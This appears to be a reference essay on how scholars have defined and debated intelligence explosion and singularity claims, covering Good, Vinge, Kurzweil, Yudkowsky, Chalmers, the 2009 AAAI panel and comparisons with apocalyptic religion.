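# Scholarly standards for discussing intelligence explosion and singularity claims

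## What do "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" mean?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones. Writers often use "singularity" as a synonym, but it is a looser term for a technological turning point, and they have meant at least four different things by it. The statistician Irving John Good named the intelligence explosion and made the classic argument for it in 1965. Researchers have disagreed since then about whether such an event is possible, likely or close. Some count it among the most important questions about the future, while others dismiss it as speculation or even as a kind of religion. The two sides have quite often been discussing different claims.

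### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave most of the paper to a theory of how the brain works, which he thought a designer of such a machine would need. The argument that made the paper famous takes up only a few sentences. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity, and he went from there to the explosion almost at once. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the steps:

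1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes every human at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual task.
3. So the machine is better than any human at designing machines, and it can design one more intelligent than the best that humans could design.
4. If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then that machine is itself one of the things humans can design. So it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
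5. Similar reasoning applies to the second machine, the third, and so on. If each machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

The fourth step infers that a machine better than us at design can design a machine better than itself. The fifth step needs slightly more than Good's definition provides. It also assumes that more intelligence keeps bringing more skill at design, and that there is always a better machine to find. The five steps don't specify how large the gains are or how much time passes between them. If each gain were half the previous one, the machines would keep improving forever, but their total gain would never reach twice the first gain.

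Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traces the expectation that machines would overtake people to a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing, and the runaway mechanism to a 1959 paper by Good. Good's 1965 version added a prediction and a proviso that are easy to mistake for parts of the argument. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He also wrote that it would be the last invention humans need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

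Later writers use *recursive self-improvement* to mean the process in which AI helps design better AI. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term broadly, whether humans do almost all the work or none of it, whether systems modify their own files or build a new model from scratch, and whether the gains explode or quickly fizzle out. In this sense recursive self-improvement is already happening, since AI systems help write the code for their successors and run experiments to improve them. An intelligence explosion is one possible outcome of the process.

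*Superintelligence*, the modern counterpart of Good's "ultraintelligence", means an AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. There is no agreed measure of "far". Chalmers proposed that the AI be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, cited in the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), set their minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level of general intelligence. Both thresholds make sense only if humans and machines can be placed on a common scale. Chalmers openly adopted that assumption as a simplification, and some critics reject it.

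### Four senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has a different origin. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but attributed the singularity more narrowly to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected within thirty years. He thought this might happen through AI, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain.

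Vinge called the event a singularity because it is a point "where our models must be discarded". People forecast the future from their experience of a world in which humans are the cleverest agents, and that experience stops being a guide once something cleverer drives events. He reported that science-fiction writers were already running into this problem, because even their most careful extrapolations reached a point beyond which they could not see. In this sense a singularity is a limit on prediction, and it could in principle arrive without any runaway. Vinge did not treat the limit as absolute, since he discussed what might lie beyond it, including human extinction. He also used Good's runaway to explain why change would then come so quickly, so two of the senses already appear together in his essay.

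The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word "singularity" to a much larger public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Its opening chapter, available from the Kurzweil Library as *The Six Epochs*, defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. His case rests on exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. He compares it to lily pads that double in number every few days. They cover less than one per cent of a lake for months, and then cover all of it after seven more doublings. Kurzweil's models had the rate of progress doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

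That is a claim about accelerating change across technology as a whole, and it does not require any machine to design its successor. Kurzweil also used the word in other senses. The same chapter compares the singularity to a black hole's event horizon and describes it as the culmination of a merger between humans and their technology. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he uses the word for an event, around 2045, in which people expand their brains with artificial neurons in the cloud. He says he chose the metaphor because it captures our inability to comprehend such a radical shift, which brings him close to Vinge.

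In the mathematical sense relevant here, a singularity is a point in time at which a quantity in a model goes to infinity. Chalmers illustrates it with an argument that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings within four years. Almost nobody expects a real quantity to do this. Chalmers points to physical limits, Kurzweil wrote in both books that rates of change would stay finite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes the infinity in such models will happen. The usual view is that the model stops matching reality before it reaches the singularity.

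### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 Yudkowsky was annoyed at hearing these ideas mixed together. In an essay that year on the blog of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he sorted believers into three schools and described a core claim and a strong claim for each.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates future change | Progress follows smooth curves, so one can date new technologies fairly precisely |
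| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Only an equally smart mind could foresee it, so the future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can build still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction |

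Yudkowsky observed that the core claims of the three schools support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might make a prediction for 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Any prediction about that period contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. This one also contradicts the strong explosion claim, which holds that progress would outpace the old trend once machines did the inventing. So evidence for one school can count against another, and a writer who borrows freely from all three may hold a position that cannot be true.

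Yudkowsky advocated the third school, and others have divided the subject differently. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays by advocates and sceptics, Eden, Moor and colleagues distinguished a singularity of artificial minds from one of enhanced humans. They found that only acceleration and discontinuity were common to every account. Thorstad builds on this by asking, for any singularity hypothesis, which quantity grows, how its growth accelerates, and what discontinuity in history results.

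The sentence "the singularity is near" can be read in four ways. In Good's sense, it means that AI systems will soon start a rapid run of improvements to AI; in Vinge's, that forecasting will soon fail; in Kurzweil's, that technological change will soon be fast enough to remake human life; and in the mathematical sense, that some curve has a vertical asymptote at an early date. Evidence for one reading may do little to support another. Kurzweil's figure that a dollar in 2024 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005 is decent support for his reading but weak support for Good's, because human engineers could have produced the whole improvement. Similarly, the objection that nothing physical grows to infinity refutes only the mathematical reading. The word "near" is also ambiguous, since Kurzweil's date was forty years away when he published it and Chalmers was content with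 "within centuries".

Careful authors also make mistakes about these terms. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, says that later authors renamed Good's explosion "the Singularity", citing Vinge and Kurzweil. This is partly right about Vinge and less accurate about Kurzweil.

### Five claims that need different support

Using "intelligence explosion" in Good's sense removes only part of the confusion. People who say that an intelligence explosion is coming usually make five claims at once: that a feedback loop exists, that it accelerates, that it leads to a very large increase in intelligence, that this happens by a certain time, and that it has particular consequences for humanity. One can accept some of these claims without accepting the others.

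Researchers can test whether a feedback loop exists by observing how much AI systems contribute to AI research and whether better AI results. It helps to specify which loop a claim is about. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates AI-driven improvement of software, of chip technology and of chip production. The delays in these loops differ greatly, since training a new model takes much less time than building a new chip factory.

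A feedback loop accelerates when each round brings a larger gain than the last or takes less time, but a loop can exist without either happening. AI assistance might speed up research only by a fixed factor, or the gains might shrink as researchers use up the easy ideas. A claim of acceleration therefore needs both a model of the process and measurements of the quantities in the model, especially how much progress extra research effort produces as the problems get harder.

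Many things accelerate for a while and then flatten, so how far the process goes is a separate question. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Extrapolating a well-known 1960 model of that growth gave an infinite population by 2026, but the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. Anyone who expects AI to far exceed human ability needs reasons to think that the physical and practical limits are far above the human level. Chalmers offers one such reason when he says that it would be surprising if human brains were close to the best that physics allows.

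Claims about timing need forecasts with stated dates and a method whose past record readers can inspect. Good's reasoning contains no date, so it does not support his guess about the twentieth century, and the failure of that guess does not refute the reasoning. Vinge at least gave dates that readers can check, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

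Early authors started from similar premises but drew very different conclusions about what an intelligence explosion or singularity would mean for humanity. Good opened his paper by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge wrote in his abstract that the human era will end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrives. Kurzweil looked forward to overcoming the limits of the body. Choosing among these views requires arguments about what such machines would aim for and who could control them, as well as some view of what is worth wanting, none of which a growth curve provides.

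The division also makes it easier to see which claim is in dispute. Thorstad, for instance, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claims about acceleration and how far it would go. Evidence that AI now writes a great deal of code is relevant to the first claim but does not by itself answer his objections.

### What counts as a scholarly standard

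Scholarly standards for this subject are norms about definition, argument, prediction, evidence and burden of proof. Eden and colleagues wanted the singularity hypothesis restated as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture". A conjecture is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. They sent prospective contributors fifteen questions, starting with what exactly the hypothesis claims and whether anything could refute or corroborate it.

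A norm of definition is that writers should say which sense of a word they intend and keep to it. Yudkowsky added that a definition alone is not yet a thesis. His example was an old text by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, which defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest but drew no conclusion from the definition. An argument needs premises that lead to its conclusion. Chalmers thought stating them was especially useful for speculative topics, because an opponent can then see which premise to deny and what would follow from denying it. A prediction should come with a date or some other sign that would show it had failed. Vinge supplied one in 1993, when he wrote that if no singularity was coming, computer hardware would stop improving along its usual curve in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work. Evidence has to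 bear on whichever of the five claims above is at issue.

The burden of proof is the obligation to supply evidence before asking others to accept a claim or act on it. Thorstad places it on advocates of the intelligence explosion hypothesis because he thinks sustained, very fast growth in machine intelligence is initially implausible and so needs unusually strong support. Others may dispute how implausible it is, or how much proof people should demand before taking precautions.

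All of these norms also apply to critics. Someone who calls the singularity a fantasy should say which sense they mean and which of the five claims they think is false. A sceptic who says that AI progress will level off is also making a forecast, and should be willing to say roughly when and at what level.

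## Why did many scientists and philosophers distrust the idea?

Until about 2010, most of the scientists and philosophers best placed to examine the intelligence explosion ignored it, and several of those who did comment were scornful. Some thought that a premise was false, that a key term was undefined, or that a forecast rested on careless extrapolation. Others disliked how enthusiasts wrote, whom they associated with, or where they published. Only objections to the content can show that a claim is wrong or unsupported, but the others may still be decent reasons for not spending time on it, since nobody can read everything and a writer's reputation is a quick guide to what is worth reading.

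### A neglected paper and a popular story

Few people took up Good's paper, although he was an eminent statistician and published it in *Advances in Computers*, a scholarly series. Chalmers reports that the paper was "largely unappreciated at the time" but does not say why. One likely reason is that its few sentences on an intelligence explosion left Good's colleagues little to test or extend.

Another reason for the distrust was that AI researchers soon had cause to regret bold forecasts. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1970, Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected human-level machine intelligence in three to eight years. According to *The End Is A.I.* in Popular Science, this sort of optimism cost the field funding for decades. Researchers who had lived through that had good reason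 not to bring up ultraintelligent machines with funding agencies.

Science-fiction writers were less hesitant to discuss the idea. Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article and used it in his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, the philosopher Max More credits the novel with making the term popular. Vinge wrote the 1993 essay for a more respectable occasion, a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. The novelist Damien Broderick followed with *The Spike* in 1997. Broderick (2012) calls it the first book-length treatment of the singularity and traces the broader idea of accelerating change to an earlier article in the science-fiction magazine *Analog*.

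Fiction gave the idea a memorable name and vivid pictures of what might follow, but it also made the idea easy to dismiss as entertainment. The novelist Cory Doctorow, who had written several singularity stories, wrote in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device* that they had "the same relation to futurism as romance novels do to love". A scholarly article, *There and Back Again*, credits such novels with more influence, arguing that they encourage belief in the singularity and digital immortality by making both seem normal.

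*Popular Science* later criticized the singularity idea because a science-fiction writer had proposed it. This overlooks Good's earlier proposal, and the objection would be weak even if it were accurate, because where a claim first appeared doesn't affect whether it is true.

### The Extropians

The Extropians, the technological optimists whose definition of the singularity Yudkowsky criticised, added immortality and politics to the idea. From 1988, More edited their magazine, *Extropy*. *The Extropian Creed* dates their e-mail list to 1991 and their first conference to 1994, and describes More's outlook as roughly a mix of Ayn Rand's hostility to the state and Nietzsche's ideas about morality. The movement's FAQ, part of which survives in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, included "What is the Singularity?" alongside questions about nanotechnology, uploading (copying a mind into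 a computer) and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later).

Reboil's *Extropy* lists the contents of the magazine's seventeen issues, which were a strange mixture. The economist Robin Hanson wrote about betting markets as a way to encourage an honest consensus, and the roboticist Hans Moravec contributed two articles. Other pieces had titles such as "Deep Anarchy", "What's Wrong With Death?" and "A Memetic Approach to 'Selling' Cryonics". Hal Finney wrote about electronic cash and Nick Szabo about smart contracts, years before cryptocurrencies made both subjects familiar, so the magazine's eccentricity was not a reliable sign that the ideas in it were worthless.

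Newspapers enjoyed the Extropians' eccentricity. A 1995 cover story in The Observer summed up the Extropian future as space travel, "immortality, huge pectoral muscles" and an end to big government and cellulite. In 2007, the political blog Amor Mundi called the movement a "technophilic libertopian cult".

An academic who first encountered the idea of an intelligence explosion in this setting had to separate it from the other beliefs presented with it. Good's argument doesn't depend on those beliefs, so someone could think cryonics hopeless and anarchism foolish and still accept every step. But a reader who sees a group hold several unlikely beliefs may reasonably suspect that its members accept claims too easily, and may stop reading before reaching the argument.

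Some of the Extropians' discussion was careful. In September 1998 Vinge, Hanson, Yudkowsky and others debated the singularity on the group's e-mail list, and fifteen of the posts are preserved in a selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Finney began by asking whether humans could understand posthumans at all, which directly challenged the idea that the future becomes unpredictable. However, no referee had checked the posts, and few academics would have thought to look for them on an e-mail list.

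### "The rapture of the nerds"

The best-known insult to the singularity, "the rapture of the nerds", probably started as a joke among its believers. It refers to the Rapture, the moment in one strand of Christian belief when Jesus takes the faithful up to heaven. Writers often credit the phrase to the Scottish science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod, as does an explainer from New Zealand, *The rapture of the nerds* (2009). But MacLeod had already said in a 2007 interview, Velcro City Tourist Board's *Science fiction and politics*, that an Extropian, whom he did not name, had coined it in an article making fun of the movement, and that his own "the Rapture for nerds" was a riff on it.

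MacLeod's version comes from his 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. Shalizi quoted it in a review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (1999). The business magazine Red Herring (1999) reported that Extropians joked about "the technorapture", which fits MacLeod's account.

MacLeod told the interviewer that he had no objection to the singularity in principle, and it happens in his novel. But he suspected that human-level AI was much harder to build than people supposed, which is an objection to the idea itself. He also suspected that the idea was popular because people have long tended to expect some superhuman power to transform the world. This second suspicion is about the believers, and it could be true whether or not such AI is ever built.

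Others compared the singularity to religion as a criticism. In *The non-existence of posthumans* (2001), the novelist Charles Stross defended Vinge against a fellow writer, Steve Stirling, who had called the singularity a thinly secularised religious concept. The post Stross was answering also made a more useful complaint, that believers expect exponential curves to keep rising. Vinge was used to the religious comparison by July 2010, when he replied in *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk at an AI conference, that one could find religious analogies "in all directions" (Vinge, 2010).

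### Kurzweil's books and the Singularity Institute

Kurzweil gave the singularity dates and charts and brought it a very large readership. He also had a solid record as an inventor, with successful companies in text recognition, synthetic speech and electronic music. But he tied the singularity closely to personal survival. *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), written with Terry Grossman, advised readers on how to live long enough to reach technologies that would let them live indefinitely. His style did not help with academics either. In a 2001 piece for the website Edge, he called the singularity "the cutting edge of evolution on our planet". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci questioned Kurzweil himself in the subtitle of *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* (2011), asking whether he was a "visionary genius or pseudoscientific crank".

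One of the better objections to Kurzweil's reasoning came from Doctorow, who interviewed him for the science-fiction magazine *Asimov's*. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil had suggested that computers could arrive at a working model of a human brain by a kind of artificial evolution, in which a program generates a huge number of variants, keeps those that do best on some test, varies them again and repeats. Doctorow pointed out that this works only if there is a test, and asked how a machine could tell which of a trillion candidate brains was most like a conscious mind, or most like a particular person's. Kurzweil conceded that this step was "a sleight of hand". He said that his next book dealt with the problem by drawing on what scientists were learning about the brain, and that they would be able to reverse-engineer it in about twenty years. His answer therefore depended on a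 forecast, though readers could at least check it.

The activism of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, gave academics another reason for caution. The institute aimed to make sure that the first superintelligence would be friendly, and it ran annual Singularity Summits to publicise the subject. An organisation with a cause and donors has an interest in making its subject seem important. The Summits also presented the arguments to a popular audience. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal often critical of such hopes for technology, watched Kurzweil speak last at that year's Summit in New York and run twenty minutes over. The blogger compared him to a king who comes down after the play to give his judgment. One unsympathetic impression is weak evidence about a whole conference, and the Summit also attracted serious newcomers such as Chalmers, who says that an invitation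 to speak there spurred him to think further about the subject.

### The engineers' magazine

In June 2008, *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large professional society for engineers, devoted an issue to the singularity. Its editors invited about half a dozen outside authors, most of whom had not publicly taken a side. Glenn Zorpette explained the choice in the introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, and complained that the debate was "too rarely a real argument" and too preoccupied with avoiding death.

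Zorpette's own criticism did not always improve the standard of debate. He asked why a mere journalist should doubt Kurzweil's view that some people now alive will live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." He then made more substantial complaints about loose extrapolation and a poor grasp of neuroscience. He stressed most that enthusiasts predicted the great advances would come just soon enough to save their own lives. Such convenient timing is a good reason to check a forecast carefully, but hoping to live forever doesn't make someone wrong about computers.

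The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), attacked the habit of extrapolating exponential growth to its logical conclusion. The physicist Richard Jones argued, according to the summaries in Nanowerk News (2008), that tiny robots able to repair every bodily flaw would violate the laws of physics. The science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and thought scientists should attend to problems such as poverty and climate change.

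Most of this criticism was about uploading, medical robots and consciousness. Zorpette described machines producing ever smarter machines and noted that some versions of the singularity leave out eternal life, but he offered no argument against those versions. He even granted much of what they need, calling the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and agreeing with most philosophers he had in mind that a machine could eventually reproduce all its functions. None of Nanowerk's nine one-line summaries mentions machines that design better machines. An engineer could therefore have finished the issue with good reasons to doubt that anyone would upload a mind by the 2030s, without learning whether Good's feedback loop would accelerate.

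### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The most authoritative judgment of the period came from AI researchers. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on AI's long-term future. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it, and AAAI lists 25 members, including the chairs. The members included Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist; Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, who worked on machine learning; Sebastian Thrun, known for self-driving cars; and Barbara Grosz, who studied language and collaboration. The list does not include Vinge, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky or any other prominent defender of the intelligence explosion.

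The members divided into three subgroups. Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised each subgroup's work that August in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

| Subgroup | Chair | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, concerns, control | David McAllester | Popular hopes and fears, the intelligence explosion, loss of control |
| Shorter-term challenges | Milind Tambe | Privacy, cooperation between people and machines, malicious uses of AI |
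| Ethical and legal issues | David Waltz | Liability for machines' decisions, machines that appear to have feelings |

AAAI's page gives Tambe's subgroup a different title, "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". The panel's brief also included considering when AI might succeed at various things. But the chairs' report contains no dates or probabilities for human-level AI, and this subgroup's part covers problems that were already foreseeable, such as future malware that might learn about its victims and secretly act against them.

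After several months of e-mails and phone calls, the panel met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, and the chairs wanted to recall that example of scientists taking responsibility for their work. But they noted that the biologists had met during a moratorium on a fast-moving technology, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

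The best-known finding was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The first subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to shift attention to AI's benefits and shorter-term problems.

A less often quoted recommendation came from some panellists, who wanted more research to "better define 'intelligence explosion'" and to distinguish different classes of accelerating intelligence. The chairs expected this technical work to clarify how likely such events were and what risks each variant would bring. The panel also supported research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes.

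The two pieces of advice are hard to combine. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion and separate its variants, it was early to tell the public that one was unlikely. The chairs described it as the possibility that computers will one day design computers more intelligent than themselves, which covers the start of Good's loop but not how fast it would run or how far it would go. Different panellists may have held the two views, and a person can reasonably doubt an idea while wanting a better definition of it, but the summary does not show how the panel weighed the two.

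Horvitz and Selman published hardly any evidence for the scepticism. They said that the subgroup had reviewed earlier writings, but they cited none of them on this point and reported no vote, survey, forecast or technical argument. The closest they came to giving a reason was the remark about disappointing progress, which they made while comparing the two Asilomar meetings. Slow progress is relevant to when human-level AI might arrive, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen once AI systems could do the research, because human researchers set the earlier pace. The panel wanted scientists to explain to the public why they were comfortable, but the summary does not include that explanation.

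The opinion of 25 leading researchers is still worth something, because they knew better than most people how far existing methods were from human ability. A short interim report for a general audience is also not the place for a full argument. But readers could not tell whether the panelists had found a flaw in Good's reasoning, thought the matter too distant to worry about, or simply disliked the popular versions. AAAI's page for the panel lists the interim report and slides from a 2009 briefing, but no final report.

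Popular versions of the idea affected how the chairs framed the subject. The chairs illustrated the hopeful side with Kurzweil and the fearful side with novels and films about robots that escape control. Yet Good had raised the problem of control in 1965, and the panel's brief named both Good and Vinge. Some panellists felt that Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film had created a sense of urgency among non-experts. This publicity was partly why the experts discussed the idea, and they treated it as a problem of public anxiety as well as a scientific question.

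### Chalmers's diagnosis and Pigliucci's complaint

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers wrote that few philosophers, cognitive scientists or AI researchers had taken a great interest in the singularity, though one might have expected them to. He named some exceptions, including Moravec, Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had organised symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000. The rest of the discussion had taken place in internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. Chalmers thought the resistance was a shame, and suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavour" might explain it.

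Chalmers suggested that the idea's speculative nature perhaps put academics off, but that can't be the whole explanation. Academic philosophers had already argued at length about his work on zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no consciousness. Unlike zombies, the singularity was associated with a diet plan and a predicted date for the end of the human era. Those associations probably put academics off at least as much as the idea's speculative nature did.

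Chalmers and the AAAI panel had similar views about the pace of AI. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100. Unlike the panel, he concluded that even a small chance of such an important event made it worth studying.

Pigliucci's reaction shows what a respectable philosopher risked by taking up the subject. He heard Chalmers give an early version of the paper at the City University of New York in 2009 and wrote about it the next day on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009). He called the performance "abysmal" and said it was precisely the sort of thing that gives philosophy a bad name. He accused Chalmers of reading too much science fiction, compared him unfavourably with Star Trek fans and made fun of his haircut. When readers objected, he added a postscript that repeated the joke about the hair and said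 that no blog is a place for scholarly discussions.

Along with the jokes, Pigliucci made several substantive objections. He said that Chalmers extrapolated from the growth of computing power without understanding what causes intelligence, and refused to define human-level AI or the two higher levels in his argument. He also said that Chalmers gave no positive reasons for his premises and left it to others to refute them. His last objection was to the phrase "absent defeaters", meaning unless something gets in the way, which Chalmers attached to every step. Pigliucci argued that if anything could count as a defeater, the conclusion amounted to saying that something is true unless it isn't.

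These are fair demands to make of any argument, but they apply poorly to the published paper, where Chalmers defined all three levels and gave reasons for each premise. He said that hardware trends were a poor guide because the main obstacle was software. He also limited defeaters to things that stop intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as disasters or a decision not to proceed, and pointed out that the broader definition would make the conclusion nearly trivial. He may have tightened the argument after the talk, so the paper does not prove that Pigliucci misreported what he said there. Pigliucci's question about whether anyone can measure intelligence on a single scale was harder to answer.

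In The Brains Blog's *The Singularity, Again*, the philosopher Richard Brown disputed Pigliucci's account of the talk, which Brown had also attended. Brown could not remember whether Chalmers had used the word "extrapolation", but he was sure the argument did not depend on it. As he understood it, Chalmers had reasoned that if evolution, a blind process, could produce human intelligence, people could probably do at least as well. Brown thought Pigliucci's "adolescent ad hominem abuse" harmed philosophy's reputation more than Chalmers had.

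Brown's post also describes a seminar at which other philosophers questioned Chalmers about the paper. One of them, Ned Block, suggested that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" that would not explode. Brown thought Chalmers had a sufficient answer, but Block's suggestion was about how minds work, and people could debate it on its merits.

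## Does the comparison with religion count against the claims?

People who compare belief in the singularity to a religion may mean that it resembles one, that it grew out of one, or that its believers have no evidence for it. These charges need separate answers, because any of them can be true when the others are false. Only a lack of evidence is a direct reason to reject a claim. Religious resemblances or origins are at most a reason to examine the evidence more closely, and most scholars who have studied them do not present them as refutations.

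### Resemblance to apocalyptic religion

Apocalypticism is the expectation that the present world will soon end and give way to a transformed one. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, compared its early Jewish and Christian forms with popular books on robotics and AI. He identified three elements in both: people feel alienated in the world as it is, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies.

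In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci laid out the parallels between ancient apocalyptic writing and the work of Moravec and Kurzweil. His ancient sources included 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation, and his main modern sources were two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil. The ancient writers thought that good people suffer under the forces of evil, and that God would soon found a new kingdom and give them glorified, angelic bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil complain instead about the human body, because it learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies after a few decades. They expect people to escape it by copying their minds into machines and living in virtual worlds, while intelligence spreads outwards until the universe itself can think. They also expect machines to bring back the dead as simulations. They treat evolution, rather than God, as the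 power that guarantees the outcome.

The parallels are close for those two authors and looser for others whom Geraci discusses. Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies, and David Levy does not say clearly whether anyone will upload a mind. The parallels are weaker still for Good, whose argument contains no complaint about the body, no heaven and no life after death. He remarks that human survival depends on building the machine early, which makes it sound rather like a saviour, but his argument does not rely on this remark.

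Geraci studied popular books because they shape public debate and funding, and he uses the name "Apocalyptic AI" for writing that shows these parallels. He therefore established that an influential apocalyptic strand exists, but not how many of the people who expect an intelligence explosion belong to it. He also thinks the religious themes matter socially whether or not the predictions are plausible, so he does not use the resemblance to refute those predictions.

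Geraci also makes a stronger claim, that widespread Judaeo-Christian beliefs caused these expectations. Similar texts are weak evidence of that, since two groups can arrive at similar hopes separately. His evidence from Japan is better. Shinto finds spiritual power in trees, rocks and manufactured things. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots, and people have tended to welcome robots into ordinary life instead of hoping to escape into them. This fits the idea that religion influences what people want from machines, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of religion. Geraci and Robinson also report an early dissent from Noreen Herzfeld, who noted in 2002 that advocates of a digital posthumanity were at odds with most of what Christianity promises.

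In *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012), the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compared Kurzweil with three modern American evangelicals, Hal Lindsey, Rick Warren and Rob Bell. He chose them because their books, whose combined sales he thought might exceed 100 million, both reflect and influence what many Christians expect. He asked how each writer thought the future would differ from the present, what would cause the change, and whether it would come in stages.

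Lindsey came closest to Kurzweil. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), written with Carole Carlson, he predicted that Jesus would take believers up into the sky. After seven years of tribulation and a thousand years of peace, Jesus would take apart the atoms of our galaxy and reassemble them as a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil divides cosmic history into six epochs, with the singularity at the end of the fifth and intelligence spreading through all matter in the sixth. Cole-Turner found that both men expect the changes to come within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance.

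Lindsey expects God to bring about the whole change and thinks technology mostly makes human troubles worse, whereas Kurzweil gives technology the decisive role and expects something godlike to appear only at the end. The features their predictions share are also not very distinctive. A government's plan to phase out petrol cars, for example, has stages, runs for about a generation, and is published beforehand. Kurzweil and Lindsey differ from the planners in the size of the change they expect. That is a good reason to ask for strong support, but it does not make either of them wrong.

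How Lindsey and Kurzweil reached their forecasts matters more. Lindsey took a saying of Jesus about "this generation", assumed that a generation lasts about forty years, and counted from the founding of Israel in 1948. Kurzweil extrapolated from measurements of technological progress. Extrapolation can go badly wrong, but a critic can examine the data, propose a different curve, and check a few years later which one fits better.

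The anthropologist Beth Singler describes communities of believers who aim to perfect human rationality and deride religion, yet return to religious tropes and narratives. So atheists can still think in religious patterns. But anthropologists generally avoid ruling on whether the beliefs they study are true. People can also tell a religious story about something real, as Lindsey did with nuclear weapons when he read the Bible's fire and brimstone as a prophecy of nuclear war.

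### Ancestry and the genetic fallacy

Several writers have gone beyond noting a resemblance to religion and tried to trace where the idea came from, with different results. Geraci points to Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Stross, who had defended Vinge against a religious comparison in 2001, later wrote about Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox teacher and librarian who hoped that science would resurrect the dead. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* discusses Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest whose forecast for the future of intelligence was rooted in religion. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ambition to build human-level AI to eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children.

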